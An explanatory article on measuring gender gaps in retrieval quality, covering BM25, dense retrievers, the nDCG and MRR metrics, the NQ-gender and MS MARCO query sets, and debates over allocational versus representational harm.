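# Measuring gender gaps in information retrieval with female, male and neutral entity queries

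## How retrieval systems rank documents and how their rankings are scored

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a large collection that answer a person's question. A gender gap in information retrieval is a difference in how well a system does this for questions about women and for questions about men. A system serves a query worse when it ranks the useful document lower or leaves it out of the list. For example, "who was the first female prime minister of Finland" and "who was the first male prime minister of Finland" differ by one word, and each has one right answer. Suppose a system ranks a passage naming the right man first, but ranks the passage naming the right woman eighth, below seven passages about Finnish politics in general. A person asking about the woman would have to read further to find the answer, and a program that reads only the top five passages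 would miss it.

The pair comes from *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate entity queries, meaning queries about a particular person or thing. The paper's automatic filter for such queries is crude and keeps any question that contains "who", "whose", "whom", "person" or "name". "Who was the first prime minister of Finland" has no gender word but is also an entity query, and probably a more natural one than the male version, which few people would type. The team built NQ-gender, a set of 816 hand-labelled queries, from questions like these.

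### From a query to a ranked list

A query is the text a person gives a search system. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, distinguish it from the information need behind it, since the same need might be expressed as three keywords in a search box or as a full sentence to a voice assistant. The system has only the text to work with. The collection is the fixed set of documents to search, and in the benchmarks discussed here a "document" is usually about a paragraph long. A retriever scores the documents in the collection for a given query and returns them from the highest score to the lowest.

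The standard way to compute that score without any machine learning is BM25, a formula from the 1980s and 1990s that works on the words a query and a document share:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{n(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{n(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $n(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length in the collection. The IDF term is large for rare words and small for common ones, so a match on "Finland" adds far more to the score than a match on "the". The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score is reduced for long documents. Because the score counts only exact word matches, it can be low for a relevant passage. In the Finnish example, a passage that calls Anneli Jäätteenmäki "the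 first woman to lead a Finnish government" answers the female query but shares only the words "the" and "first" with it.

Neural networks offer a way around this. One design feeds the query and a document into the network together and reads off a score, but then the network has to process every document again for each new query, which is hopeless with millions of documents. A dense retriever avoids the cost by handling the two sides separately. An encoder $f$ turns each document into a vector ahead of time, turns the query into a vector when it arrives, and the score is the dot product of the two:

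$$s(d,q)=f(q)\cdot f(d)$$

The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places. If training has gone well, "woman" and "female" move a vector in similar directions, and the Jäätteenmäki passage can score highly even if it shares almost no words with the query. However, the whole passage has to fit into one vector of fixed size, so some of its content will be lost.

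The dense retriever that matters most in what follows is Contriever, which Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained without any human record of which documents answer which queries. They started from BERT, a widely used language model, and gave it a substitute task. From a piece of text 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the procedure cuts two random spans, each between 5% and 50% of the text's length, and deletes a tenth of the tokens. The two spans form a positive pair, and spans from other documents serve as negatives. Training then lowers the loss

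$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(q,k_+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,k_+)/\tau)+\sum_{i}\exp(s(q,k_i)/\tau)}$$

in which one span plays the part of the query $q$, its partner from the same document is $k_+$, the $k_i$ are the negatives, and $\tau$ is a constant that the team set to 0.05. The loss falls when the two spans from one document score higher together than either does with a stranger. Half of the training batches came from Wikipedia and half from CCNet, a collection of web pages.

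Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that coming from the same document is only a rough substitute for answering a question, and the results support this. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of Google queries, Contriever trained only on same-document pairs has an average nDCG@10, a ranking score, of 0.254, below BM25's 0.329. Further training on real pairs of questions and answering passages raises Contriever's score to 0.498. Dense retrievers are therefore not automatically better than methods that count words, and how a retriever was trained can matter more than whether it is dense. The 25 retrievers in the NQ-gender experiment are trained only on same-document pairs, each from a different random starting point.

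### Turning a ranking into a number

Scoring a ranking requires relevance judgements, which are a benchmark's records of which documents answer which queries. Each judgement normally comes from a person who read both the query and the document. With these judgements, a fixed collection and a fixed set of queries, a researcher can test any retriever without a live user by running the queries and checking where the judged documents rank. Lin, Nogueira and Yates trace this method to experiments that Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues ran in the 1960s.

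The two scores that recur in the gender studies both look at the first ten results only. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevant documents in the top ten, discounting each by its position, and divides by the best total that any ordering could achieve:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}},\qquad \text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

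In the simplest case $rel_i$ is 1 if the document in position $i$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. IDCG@10 is the same sum for a perfect ranking, with all the relevant documents at the top. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) ignores everything after the first relevant document. If that document is at rank $r_q$ for query $q$, the query scores $1/r_q$, or 0 if the top ten contains no relevant document, and MRR@10 is the mean over the set $Q$ of queries:

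$$\text{MRR@10}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

When a query has exactly one relevant document, the perfect ranking has a DCG of 1, so nDCG@10 reduces to $1/\log_2(r_q+1)$. The two scores then behave like this:

| Rank of the one relevant document | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 11 or lower | 0 | 0 |

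Both scores give most of their weight to the top ranks, MRR more so than nDCG. Moving the relevant document from first place to second lowers nDCG by 0.37 and reciprocal rank by 0.50, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers either by about 0.01. Researchers often multiply the scores by 100, or call a change of 0.01 a "point".

Average nDCG@10 falls by five points (0.05) if the relevant document drops from first place out of the top ten for one query in twenty. It falls by about the same amount if the relevant document slips from first place to second for roughly one query in seven. A person searching would notice the first change much more than the second, but the average alone does not show which one occurred.

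Reciprocal rank and nDCG@10 can also differ when a query has more than one relevant document. If a query has two and the retriever ranks one first but fails to find the other, the reciprocal rank is 1, but nDCG@10 is 0.61 because the ideal ranking would include both. nDCG scores are therefore not quite comparable between groups of queries with different numbers of documents judged relevant, even if a searcher who needs a single answer would be equally happy with the results for both groups.

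A more basic objection to averaging comes from measurement theory. Ferrante and colleagues argue that scores like MRR strictly shouldn't be averaged at all, because equal differences in score don't stand for equal differences in quality. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) relay this argument in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, refer readers to a reply by Craswell and colleagues, and continue to average, as leaderboards do. To whatever extent the objection holds, it also applies to a difference between two group averages.

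### Natural Questions, MS MARCO and BEIR

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. (Both Finnish questions are long enough, at nine words each.) They kept a query if Google's first five results included a Wikipedia page, then showed an annotator the question and that one page. The annotator marked the first paragraph, table or list that contained enough to answer the question, or recorded that nothing on the page did. Annotators found an answering passage for 49% of the questions. Passages on other Wikipedia pages might have answered a question just as well, but the annotator was not shown them.

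Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built *MS MARCO* from about a million questions in the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and some 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, an editor saw around ten passages that Bing had retrieved, wrote an answer, and marked the passages used to write it. Editors did not have to mark every passage that could answer the question, and Bajaj and colleagues describe the labels as incomplete. The labels are also all positive, as *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) notes, so an unmarked passage might be wrong, redundant or unread. According to an automatic classifier, only about 6% of the questions ask for a person as the answer. Questions about people are more common, since some, such as "barack obama age", have a number as the answer.

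*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 existing datasets in one format, covering nine tasks that range from fact-checking to finding duplicate questions. It uses nDCG@10 as the common score because some of the datasets grade relevance on several levels, which MRR cannot take into account. Its version of Natural Questions, the one most retrieval papers use, excludes questions with no answer, questions whose answer is a table, and questions with conflicting Wikipedia pages. This leaves 3,452 test queries over about 2.7 million passages.

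Most queries have very few relevance judgements. Natural Questions averages 1.2 relevant passages per query in the BEIR version, and MS MARCO averages 1.1. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that 94% of the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, which researchers use for public testing, have a single known relevant passage, and none has more than four. The worked example with one relevant document is therefore close to the normal case. This is also why MS MARCO's leaderboard uses MRR, which treats the one marked passage as the right answer and scores each system by how high it ranks that passage.

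Scoring treats every unjudged document as irrelevant, though many are relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested this by running a strong neural ranking system on those 6,980 queries. For 5,112 of them, the system ranked an unjudged passage first, which lowered its MRR. Crowd workers then compared the system's top passage with the judged passage and preferred the system's in 2,996 of these cases (59%).

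Missing judgements can also change which system looks better. In BEIR, Thakur and colleagues compared BM25 with a dense retriever called ANCE on TREC-COVID, a dataset of scientific papers about the pandemic. BM25 scored 0.656 and ANCE 0.654, but annotators had never seen 14.4% of the documents in ANCE's top-ten results, against 6.4% for BM25. When they judged the missing documents themselves, without knowing which system had retrieved them, ANCE rose to 0.735 and BM25 to 0.668.

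The same thing could happen between groups of queries. If annotators overlook good passages equally often for questions about women and about men, both averages come out too low and the difference between them shrinks somewhat. If they overlook more of the good passages about women, the female average falls for a reason unrelated to the quality of the results a searcher sees. A gap in these scores is therefore indirect evidence of a difference in how useful the results are, and that evidence is weakest when the gap is small.

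Some research on gender in search measures bias without using ranking quality. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, took MS MARCO queries with no gender in them, such as "what is a synonym for beautiful", and counted words like "he" and "she" in the retrieved passages. Their bias measure does not depend on whether those passages answer the question.

The ranking-quality measure is the average nDCG@10 or MRR@10 over the female queries minus the average over the male queries. The average over neutral queries, such as "who was the first prime minister of Finland", is a separate check that the retriever handles ordinary entity queries normally.

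## When unequal ranking quality counts as an allocational harm

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe the female–male gap, the difference between the female and male averages, as a measure of "allocational fairness". The term comes from research on systems that decide who gets a loan or a job, and a retriever doesn't obviously make decisions of that kind. A score five points lower on queries about women is a measured difference in performance. Calling it an allocational harm adds the claim that some group of people unfairly goes without something, and the score alone does not establish who they are or what they lack.

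### Where the terms come from

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, popularised the distinction between allocative and representational harms in a 2017 keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. She also wrote a conference paper on it that year, *The Problem With Bias*, with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]* quotes her definition from the talk, that an allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordination, whether or not anyone loses a resource, as when software wrongly detects blinking when East Asian people smile. According to notes on her slides by Packt Hub, allocation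 happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, while representation affects people's attitudes slowly and is hard to formalise.

Later definitions differ from hers in small ways that matter here. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) summarises *The Problem With Bias* as concerning resources or opportunities withheld from "certain people or groups", so there has to be a group that loses out. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) add that the system must allocate unfairly. This condition is needed because every bank refuses mortgages to some people, and refusal alone is not necessarily unfair. Their definition of representational harm includes failing to recognise that a group exists, and they give a search engine as an example of a system that could do this.

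Blodgett and colleagues sorted 146 papers on bias in language technology by the harm each paper named and the harm it measured. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Differences in performance between social groups were classed as representational harm. The female–male gap would therefore be a representational harm under this scheme, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues treat it as allocational. This disagreement matters little, because the category containing performance differences was a catch-all for representational harms other than stereotyping, and Blodgett and colleagues explain that most of the papers in it were too unclear to sort any further.

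Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a guide to designing harm benchmarks for language models, extend allocational harm to services as well as resources and opportunities, which would seem to include search engines. However, they reserve the term for real-world outcomes and marked none of the 17 benchmarks they examined as measuring it. They added a separate term for differences in performance, capability fairness, which holds when a system performs equally well across groups or when any difference is justified. Their example of a failure is a system that answers questions about one group less accurately than questions about another, which is very nearly what NQ-gender tests.

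Unequal ranking quality can also be called a quality-of-service harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, uses the term for systems that work less well for one person than for another, even if they withhold nothing, and gives document search as an example. The guide also counts withholding information as an allocation harm, so a bad search result could count as either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly. It defines a quality-of-service harm as a difference in how useful a system is to different groups of users, and an allocational harm as a difference in access to material resources such as jobs, housing or healthcare. Poor service can still lead to lost resources, for instance if a tool that people need at work serves some employees badly and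 their pay suffers.

Capability fairness is the best term for what the female–male gap measures. Quality-of-service harm is close, but it concerns differences between groups of users, while NQ-gender compares groups of people whom users ask about. Capability fairness covers both kinds of comparison without implying who has lost what. Calling the gap allocational requires a further argument.

### An argument for "allocational"

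Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't spell out such an argument. One that would support their term has four steps:

1. Being able to find information is a benefit.
2. Ranking scores track how easily people can find it.
3. A gap between female and male queries therefore distributes the benefit unequally between women and men.
4. The unequal distribution is unfair.

Being able to find information is a benefit, but its size varies widely. Someone who never finds the answer to the NQ-gender query "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?" has not lost anything as important as a mortgage. Information about a drug's side effects matters more, so it is easier to argue that worse health retrieval for dialect speakers is an allocational harm. The strict definition requires a material resource, which excludes most of Natural Questions. A gap on trivia can still be evidence of how the same retriever would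 behave on queries with more at stake, but someone would need to test those queries to confirm it.

Ranking scores are only loosely linked to access. They give no credit for good passages that nobody judged, and they drop sharply when the answer slips from first place to second, although most searchers would see both results. People can also scroll down or rephrase the question, so a worse ranking will often mean extra effort rather than lost access. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of search and recommendation, counts extra effort as a possible unfairness, and gives the example of a disabled traveller who has to set up special filters before a site recommends usable hotel rooms. That is a real burden, but a less serious one than having information withheld. The charge of withholding fits better where software reads the results and stops at a fixed rank, since nothing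 below that rank reaches the person.

The step from queries to women and men is the weakest. NQ-gender sorts queries by the gender of the person asked about, and women and men both ask about women. Suppose a share $w$ of women's gendered queries concern women, a share $m$ of men's do, and the female–male gap is $G$. If the retriever serves everyone alike on any given query, the difference between the average score women receive and the average score men receive is

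$$(w-m)\,G$$

If a share $w=0.6$ of women's queries and $m=0.4$ of men's queries are about women, and the rest are about men, then a five-point gap in ranking quality between the two kinds of query produces a one-point difference between female and male users. If women and men ask about women equally often, the difference is zero however large the gap is. Natural Questions doesn't record who typed each query, so neither share is known.

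Whether an unequal distribution is unfair depends partly on its cause. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that queries about women might be harder in some way, or that the collection might have poorer pages about them. Rauh and colleagues allow for justified differences, and poor source material might seem to justify a gap if the retriever ranks that material as well as possible. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes a relevant distinction by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. If we assume that the recorded data describe the world accurately, a retriever that ranks the available pages correctly has treated everyone fairly. If we assume instead that the groups are fundamentally equal with respect to the task, a systematic difference in the data is itself a product of discrimination and needs correcting. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about a gap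 that comes entirely from thin articles about women, and ranking data cannot show which assumption is right.

American discrimination law has a procedure for a similar problem. A plaintiff shows that a hiring test, for example, passes one group at a much lower rate. The employer can answer that the test serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can reply with a less discriminatory way to achieve it. Arguments about retrievers could sensibly follow a similar procedure. A developer could attribute the gap to the collection, and a critic could answer by producing a retriever with the same overall score and a smaller gap. The argument would start from the gap but depend mostly on this comparison between retrievers.

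### Who might lose

The term "allocational" is much easier to apply once we specify who loses out. At least four parties could lose out, and the female–male gap is better evidence of harm to some of them than to others.

Unequal ranking quality most obviously harms the searcher, who wanted an answer about a woman and got a worse list of results. The gap measures this loss fairly directly. But the loss falls on searchers of any gender. A girl writing a school essay on women in politics gets the same results as a male journalist researching the same topic. The loss therefore harms women as a group only to the extent that women ask more of these questions.

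Unequal ranking can also harm the woman being searched for. Rauh and colleagues point out that the subject of a text can suffer harm without ever using the system. If she is alive and depends on people finding her, as an architect or a consultant might, a low rank can lose her work, which is an allocational harm in the ordinary sense. Latanya Sweeney documented a related problem in 2013, which Crawford cited in her talk. Searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and employers who look up applicants might act on the association. Most subjects of Natural Questions queries are not in this position, and those who are historical or fictional cannot receive any resource. If the retriever fails to find a dead scientist's biography, the harm is better described as representational, in particular what Fairlearn calls erasure, where a system behaves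 as if a group or its work did not exist.

The author of a page loses readers when the page ranks low. Allocational harm describes this case best, because only one page can be first. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes positions in a ranking as rivalrous goods, meaning that one writer's gain is another's loss. But the female–male gap doesn't measure how positions are shared between female and male authors. For example, if a man wrote the best page on Anneli Jäätteenmäki and a retriever ranks it low, he is the one who loses readers. The passages in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, where an article usually has many authors and none of them earns anything from its rank.

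In some systems, a language model reads the top passages and writes the answer, so the user may never see the ranked list. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only the retriever, but they note that in such a system the retrieved text competes with what the language model already tends to produce. This could shrink or widen the gap. If the model learned the name of Finland's first female prime minister in training, a missing passage does no damage. If it didn't, it may give a fluent but wrong answer, and the user, who sees no list, has no sign that a better passage existed.

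### Equal presence in the results

Rekabsaz and Schedl define gender bias differently, as an imbalance between male and female words in the results for queries with no gender in them. Their measure, Rank Bias or RaB, gives each document $d$ a male magnitude $mag^m(d)$ and a female magnitude $mag^f(d)$, and compares the averages over the top $t$ results:

$$\text{RaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}mag^m(d_i)-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}mag^f(d_i)$$

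A retriever's score is the mean of $\text{RaB}_t(q)$ over all queries. A positive value means the results lean male. The female–male gap uses the opposite sign convention, so a negative gap means female queries fare worse.

The magnitudes come from lists of 32 male and 32 female words. In the main version, a document's magnitude is the sum of the logarithms of the listed words' counts. As printed, the formula gives a word that occurs once a value of zero, because $\log 1=0$, and is undefined for a word that never occurs, so the computation presumably adjusts the counts. In a simpler version, the magnitude is 1 if the document contains any word from the list and 0 otherwise.

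At a cutoff of five results, the main version of RaB is 0.074 for BM25 and 0.106 for BERT-Base, a neural model that reorders BM25's top 200 passages. These values have no natural unit. The simpler version gives 0.030 and 0.059, meaning that, on average, the share of top-five passages with a male word exceeded the share with a female word by 3 percentage points for BM25 and 6 for BERT-Base. All seven systems in the study leaned male. However, Rekabsaz and Schedl drew the queries from those whose results leaned furthest towards one gender or the other, then had people confirm that the queries themselves were gender-neutral, so the figures are a poor guide to how far an average search leans.

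Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tried these queries early in their work and gave them up. They object that RaB contains a hidden norm, namely that an unbiased retriever shows male and female documents equally often when a query mentions no gender. They call this an "independence assertion". In fairness research, a decision satisfies independence when its probability is the same for every group:

$$P(\delta=1\mid a)=P(\delta=1)$$

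where $\delta=1$ is a favourable decision and $a$ is the group. The condition makes no mention of whether the decision was correct, and RaB likewise ignores whether a passage answers the query. The female–male gap is closer to a criterion called equal opportunity, which compares only the cases that deserve a favourable decision ($y=1$):

$$P(\delta=1\mid y=1,a)=P(\delta=1\mid y=1)$$

For a retriever, the deserving cases are the passages that judges marked relevant, and the gap is the difference in how high those passages rank for female and male queries. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that this measure is more useful in practice. They also wanted queries that need gender information to answer, which rules out queries chosen for having no gender.

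That second reason is about the needs of their experiment and is hard to dispute. The complaint about a hidden norm is more open to dispute. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that RaB ignores how male the collection already is, but say this doesn't affect their purpose, which is to compare systems on one collection. The rise in RaB from BM25 to BERT-Base needs explaining even if nobody knows what the right level is. It is doubtful that the rise comes entirely from BERT-Base finding more relevant passages (its MRR is 0.342 against 0.192 for BM25), which might happen to contain more male words. ConvKNRM, another neural model, raised MRR to 0.268 with a RaB of 0.076, barely above BM25's, and BERT-Large had the best MRR of all with a slightly lower RaB than BERT-Base.

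A defender of RaB can also question equal opportunity, which assumes that the relevance judgements are correct. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* warns that trusting the labels can amount to assuming the problem away. Many searches also mention no gender, and a test on gendered queries doesn't cover them. When Google's image search showed almost only men for "CEO", every picture may well have been of a real chief executive. Crawford responded to attempts to correct such results by asking "whose idea of neutrality is at work". The question is difficult for both sides, because matching the world's present distribution is as much a choice as showing an even split.

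The two tests can disagree completely. A retriever might rank the right passage first for every female and every male query, so that its female–male gap is zero. But if four of its top five passages for the neutral query "what does a prime minister do" contain a male word and only the fifth contains a female one, the simpler version of RaB for that query is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, a large lean toward male. Another retriever might return perfectly even results for neutral queries but rank the answer first for male queries and third for female queries. Its RaB is zero, but its female–male gap is $0.50-1.00=-0.50$ in nDCG@10. A retriever can also get a RaB of zero by answering every question with irrelevant passages that contain no gendered words.

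RaB is therefore best read as evidence about representational harm, and it doesn't measure whether people looking for a woman can find her. Fairlearn's guide associates independence with allocation harms, and limits on a group's average error with quality-of-service harms. By that convention, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied the term "allocational" to a measure of service quality and rejected the kind of criterion usually associated with allocation harms.

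### Whether average gaps predict allocations

Even when people compete for something scarce, a difference in average scores can be a poor guide to who gets it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested this with ten language models on two tasks. In one, the models scored synthetic résumés for four real job listings, and the name on each résumé signalled one of eight combinations of gender and race. In the other, they graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection in which the $k$ highest-scoring candidates in a pool won a place.

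This gave them two things to compare for each group: a bias score computed from the models' predictions, and the actual difference in how often the group won places relative to a reference group (white men for the résumés, native speakers for the essays). They measured the second in two ways, over all candidates and over qualified candidates only. If a bias score is any use as a warning, the two should rise and fall together. The correlations were:

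| Bias score | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average did well on essays but was useless on résumés. Rank-biserial correlation did well on both. It pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, then takes the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher and subtracts the share in which the second group's does. Cyberey and colleagues suspect that the distribution of scores explains the difference between tasks. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while résumé scores were skewed and had more extreme values, which shift an average but change which candidate scores higher in only a few pairs.

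For example, suppose four candidates from group A score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and four from group B all score 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, so the average gap is zero. If each round draws one candidate at random from each group and gives the place to the higher scorer, B wins three rounds in four. The rank-biserial correlation is $0.25-0.75=-0.5$, which equals the difference between the groups' win rates. But this match depends partly on the contest format. If all eight candidates competed for a single place, the one with 0.9 would always win, and rank-biserial correlation would show the wrong group as favored. The résumé pools in the study had one candidate from each group, which is close to the one-against-one format where rank-biserial correlation works well.

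We can learn little about search from these particular correlations. A retriever answers a query about a woman and a query about a man separately, with no quota of women and men to select, so both queries can have the right passage in first place. The averages also differ, because Cyberey and colleagues averaged raw predictions before any selection, whereas nDCG@10 already depends on where documents rank. It would therefore be a mistake to read 0.13 as the likely correlation between a female–male gap and some harm to women.

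Average ranking quality can hide a gender gap when a cutoff decides the outcome. For example, a retriever might be tested on 100 female and 100 male queries, each with one relevant passage. It ranks that passage first for 80 of the female queries and leaves it out of the top ten for the other 20. For the male queries, it ranks the passage first for 46 and second for 54. Mean nDCG@10 is 0.80 for both groups, so the female–male gap on that metric is zero. But a language model that reads the top five passages would receive the relevant passage for every male query but only 80 of the female queries. Comparing the share of queries in each group with a relevant passage above the cutoff would reveal this difference, and requires no new relevance judgements.

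## How queries are labelled female, male or neutral

To compute a gap between female and male queries, researchers must first decide which queries belong in each group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count "Who was the actress that played Bee" as female because it asks about a woman. The crowd workers employed by Rekabsaz and Schedl put "earliest pregnancy symptoms" in the female group, although it neither names a woman nor has one as its answer. A retriever could do well on one kind of query and badly on the other, so a gap measured with one set of labels may not appear with another.

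### Four meanings of "query gender"

"Query gender" can mean the gender of a word in the query, of the person the query names, of the person who is the answer, or of the person searching. These often don't match. "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland" contains a gendered word and has a woman as its answer, but names nobody. "How old is tom selleck" names a man, but contains no gendered word and has a number as its answer. "Who was the first prime minister of Finland" has a man as its answer, but the wording doesn't indicate this. The searcher's gender is unknown in all three cases.

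Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024), in the book *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, separate the gender of a text's words from the gender of its subject and the gender of its author, who for a query is the searcher. They define a text's gender by its words, including those that only imply a gender, so "pregnancy nutrition tips" counts as female. Labelling therefore also involves judging what a topic suggests, and they accept that such judgements vary between cultures and people.

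None of the labelling methods below records the searcher's gender. A query's wording sometimes hints at it, but not reliably. *Refairmulate* (Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of rewritten queries, gives "best hairstyles for women" as an example of a gendered query. More women than men probably search for this, but a hairdresser of any gender might too.

### Building NQ-gender

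Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied two automatic filters to Natural Questions. The first selects entity queries by keeping questions that contain any of five words, such as "who" or "name". The second searches these queries for gendered words, using a modified part of a list that Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled in 2016 for a study of gender bias in word vectors.

The team says this process has low precision and high recall, meaning it catches most of the queries they want along with many they don't. However, recall can be high only for questions that contain one of the five words. "How old is tom selleck" would fail the entity filter, as would most questions about when someone died or where they were born. NQ-gender therefore consists largely of questions about who someone is.

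Low precision is easier to deal with, since a person can read the results and remove the mistakes. "Who starred in O Brother Where Art Thou?" passes both filters because "brother" is on the list, but here the word is part of a film title. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this a common kind of false positive in question-answering data.

Two members of the team read the filtered queries and gave each one two labels. The first is the gender of the subject, which can be female, male or neutral, with neutral covering cases like the film title. The second records whether the query has a gender constraint, meaning that its gendered word is needed to pick out the right answer. They don't give a formal test, but their examples imply one. Let $A(q)$ be the set of right answers to a query $q$, and let $q'$ be the same query with the gendered word removed or replaced by a neutral one. Then

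$$\text{constraint}(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(q')\neq A(q)\\ 0 & \text{if } A(q')=A(q)\end{cases}$$

The word "actress" in "Who was the actress that played Bee" doesn't narrow the answer, because everyone who has played Bee is female and "Who played Bee?" has the same answer. The word "sister" in "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?" does, because the family also has a brother, and asking about "the sibling" would also match the actor who plays him.

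Whether a query has a constraint depends on facts outside the query. If a man took over the role of Bee, the query would gain a constraint even though its wording stayed the same. Annotators have to know the possible answers or look them up, which is harder than recognising that "actress" refers to a woman.

Under this test, only the female query in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' Finnish example has a constraint. Removing "female" from "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?" changes the answer from Anneli Jäätteenmäki to a man, but removing "male" from the male version changes nothing because the first prime minister was a man. The same will happen for any position that a man held first, which covers most political offices. If female queries in NQ-gender have constraints more often than male ones, this could explain some of the gap between them, since a retriever has to use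 the gendered word when there is a constraint and can ignore it otherwise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't report how many queries of each gender have a constraint.

### What the 816 queries contain

Of the 816 queries, 51% (about 416) have a gender constraint, "with a gender breakdown of 59% female and 41% male". It is unclear whether this breakdown covers all 816 queries or only those with a constraint. The two percentages add up to 100, so the breakdown includes no neutral queries. If it covers all 816, about 481 queries are female and 335 are male. If it covers only the queries with a constraint, about 245 are female and 171 are male, and averages over these smaller groups would be noisier.

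The female majority is surprising because men outnumber women in the other query sets. The requirement for a gendered word probably explains it. People often need to type "female" when asking about a female prime minister, but rarely type "male" when asking about a male one. Some evidence suggests that searchers add such words when a plain query doesn't give them what they want. Seyedsalehi and colleagues' book describes a study of Bing's logs in which Raj and colleagues found about 4.7 million cases of someone repeating a query with a gendered term added. For example, "NCAA scores" might become "NCAA women's scores". But searchers also added terms for men, so this doesn't prove that the requirement caused the female majority.

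If the explanation is right, the male queries in NQ-gender are an unusual sample of questions about men. They include questions about brothers, kings and actors' fathers, but leave out many questions in which the searcher assumed the person was a man.

The labelling was done by two researchers in language technology, who Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge are not a representative sample of people. They consider this acceptable because the labels are metadata and don't involve subjective judgement. That is fair for the subject's gender, since few people would disagree about "sister", but less convincing for gender constraint, which they themselves call "somewhat subtle".

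They discarded every query on which the two annotators disagreed, but don't report how many there were. The usual way to report agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each annotator marked 51% of queries as having a constraint, they would agree on about half by chance. Agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of 0.8, which is good, while 75% would give only 0.5. Readers can't tell which value is closer to the actual kappa for NQ-gender.

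Discarding the queries that the two annotators labelled differently makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the hard cases, so the set becomes less like the questions people ask. If the annotators disagreed more often about female queries than male ones, discarding these queries also changes the comparison between the groups. Mistakes that both annotators made remain in the set, and such mistakes are a real possibility when both work on the same project and share its assumptions.

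NQ-gender is also in English only, and the method would work differently in other languages. Spanish has separate words for a female minister (*ministra*) and a male one (*ministro*), so a question about a female minister shows her gender without extra words. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". A list of gendered words would catch many more questions in Spanish than in Finnish, and the balance of female and male queries would probably change too.

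### Crowd labels for MS MARCO

Rekabsaz and Schedl produced the largest set of hand-labelled gendered queries while looking for gender-neutral ones for their bias study. They had crowd workers sort a larger pool of queries from MS MARCO. To build the pool, they took the 500 queries whose top ten results leaned furthest towards male words and the 500 whose results leaned furthest towards female words for each of seven ranking systems. The 14 lists overlapped a lot, leaving 3,924 different queries.

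Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, placed each query in one of four categories, and the majority decided. Rekabsaz and Schedl dropped the 174 queries for which all three workers chose differently. This left 3,750:

| Category | Queries |
|---|---|
| Non-gendered | 1,765 |
| Male | 1,202 |
| Female | 742 |
| Other or multiple genders | 41 |

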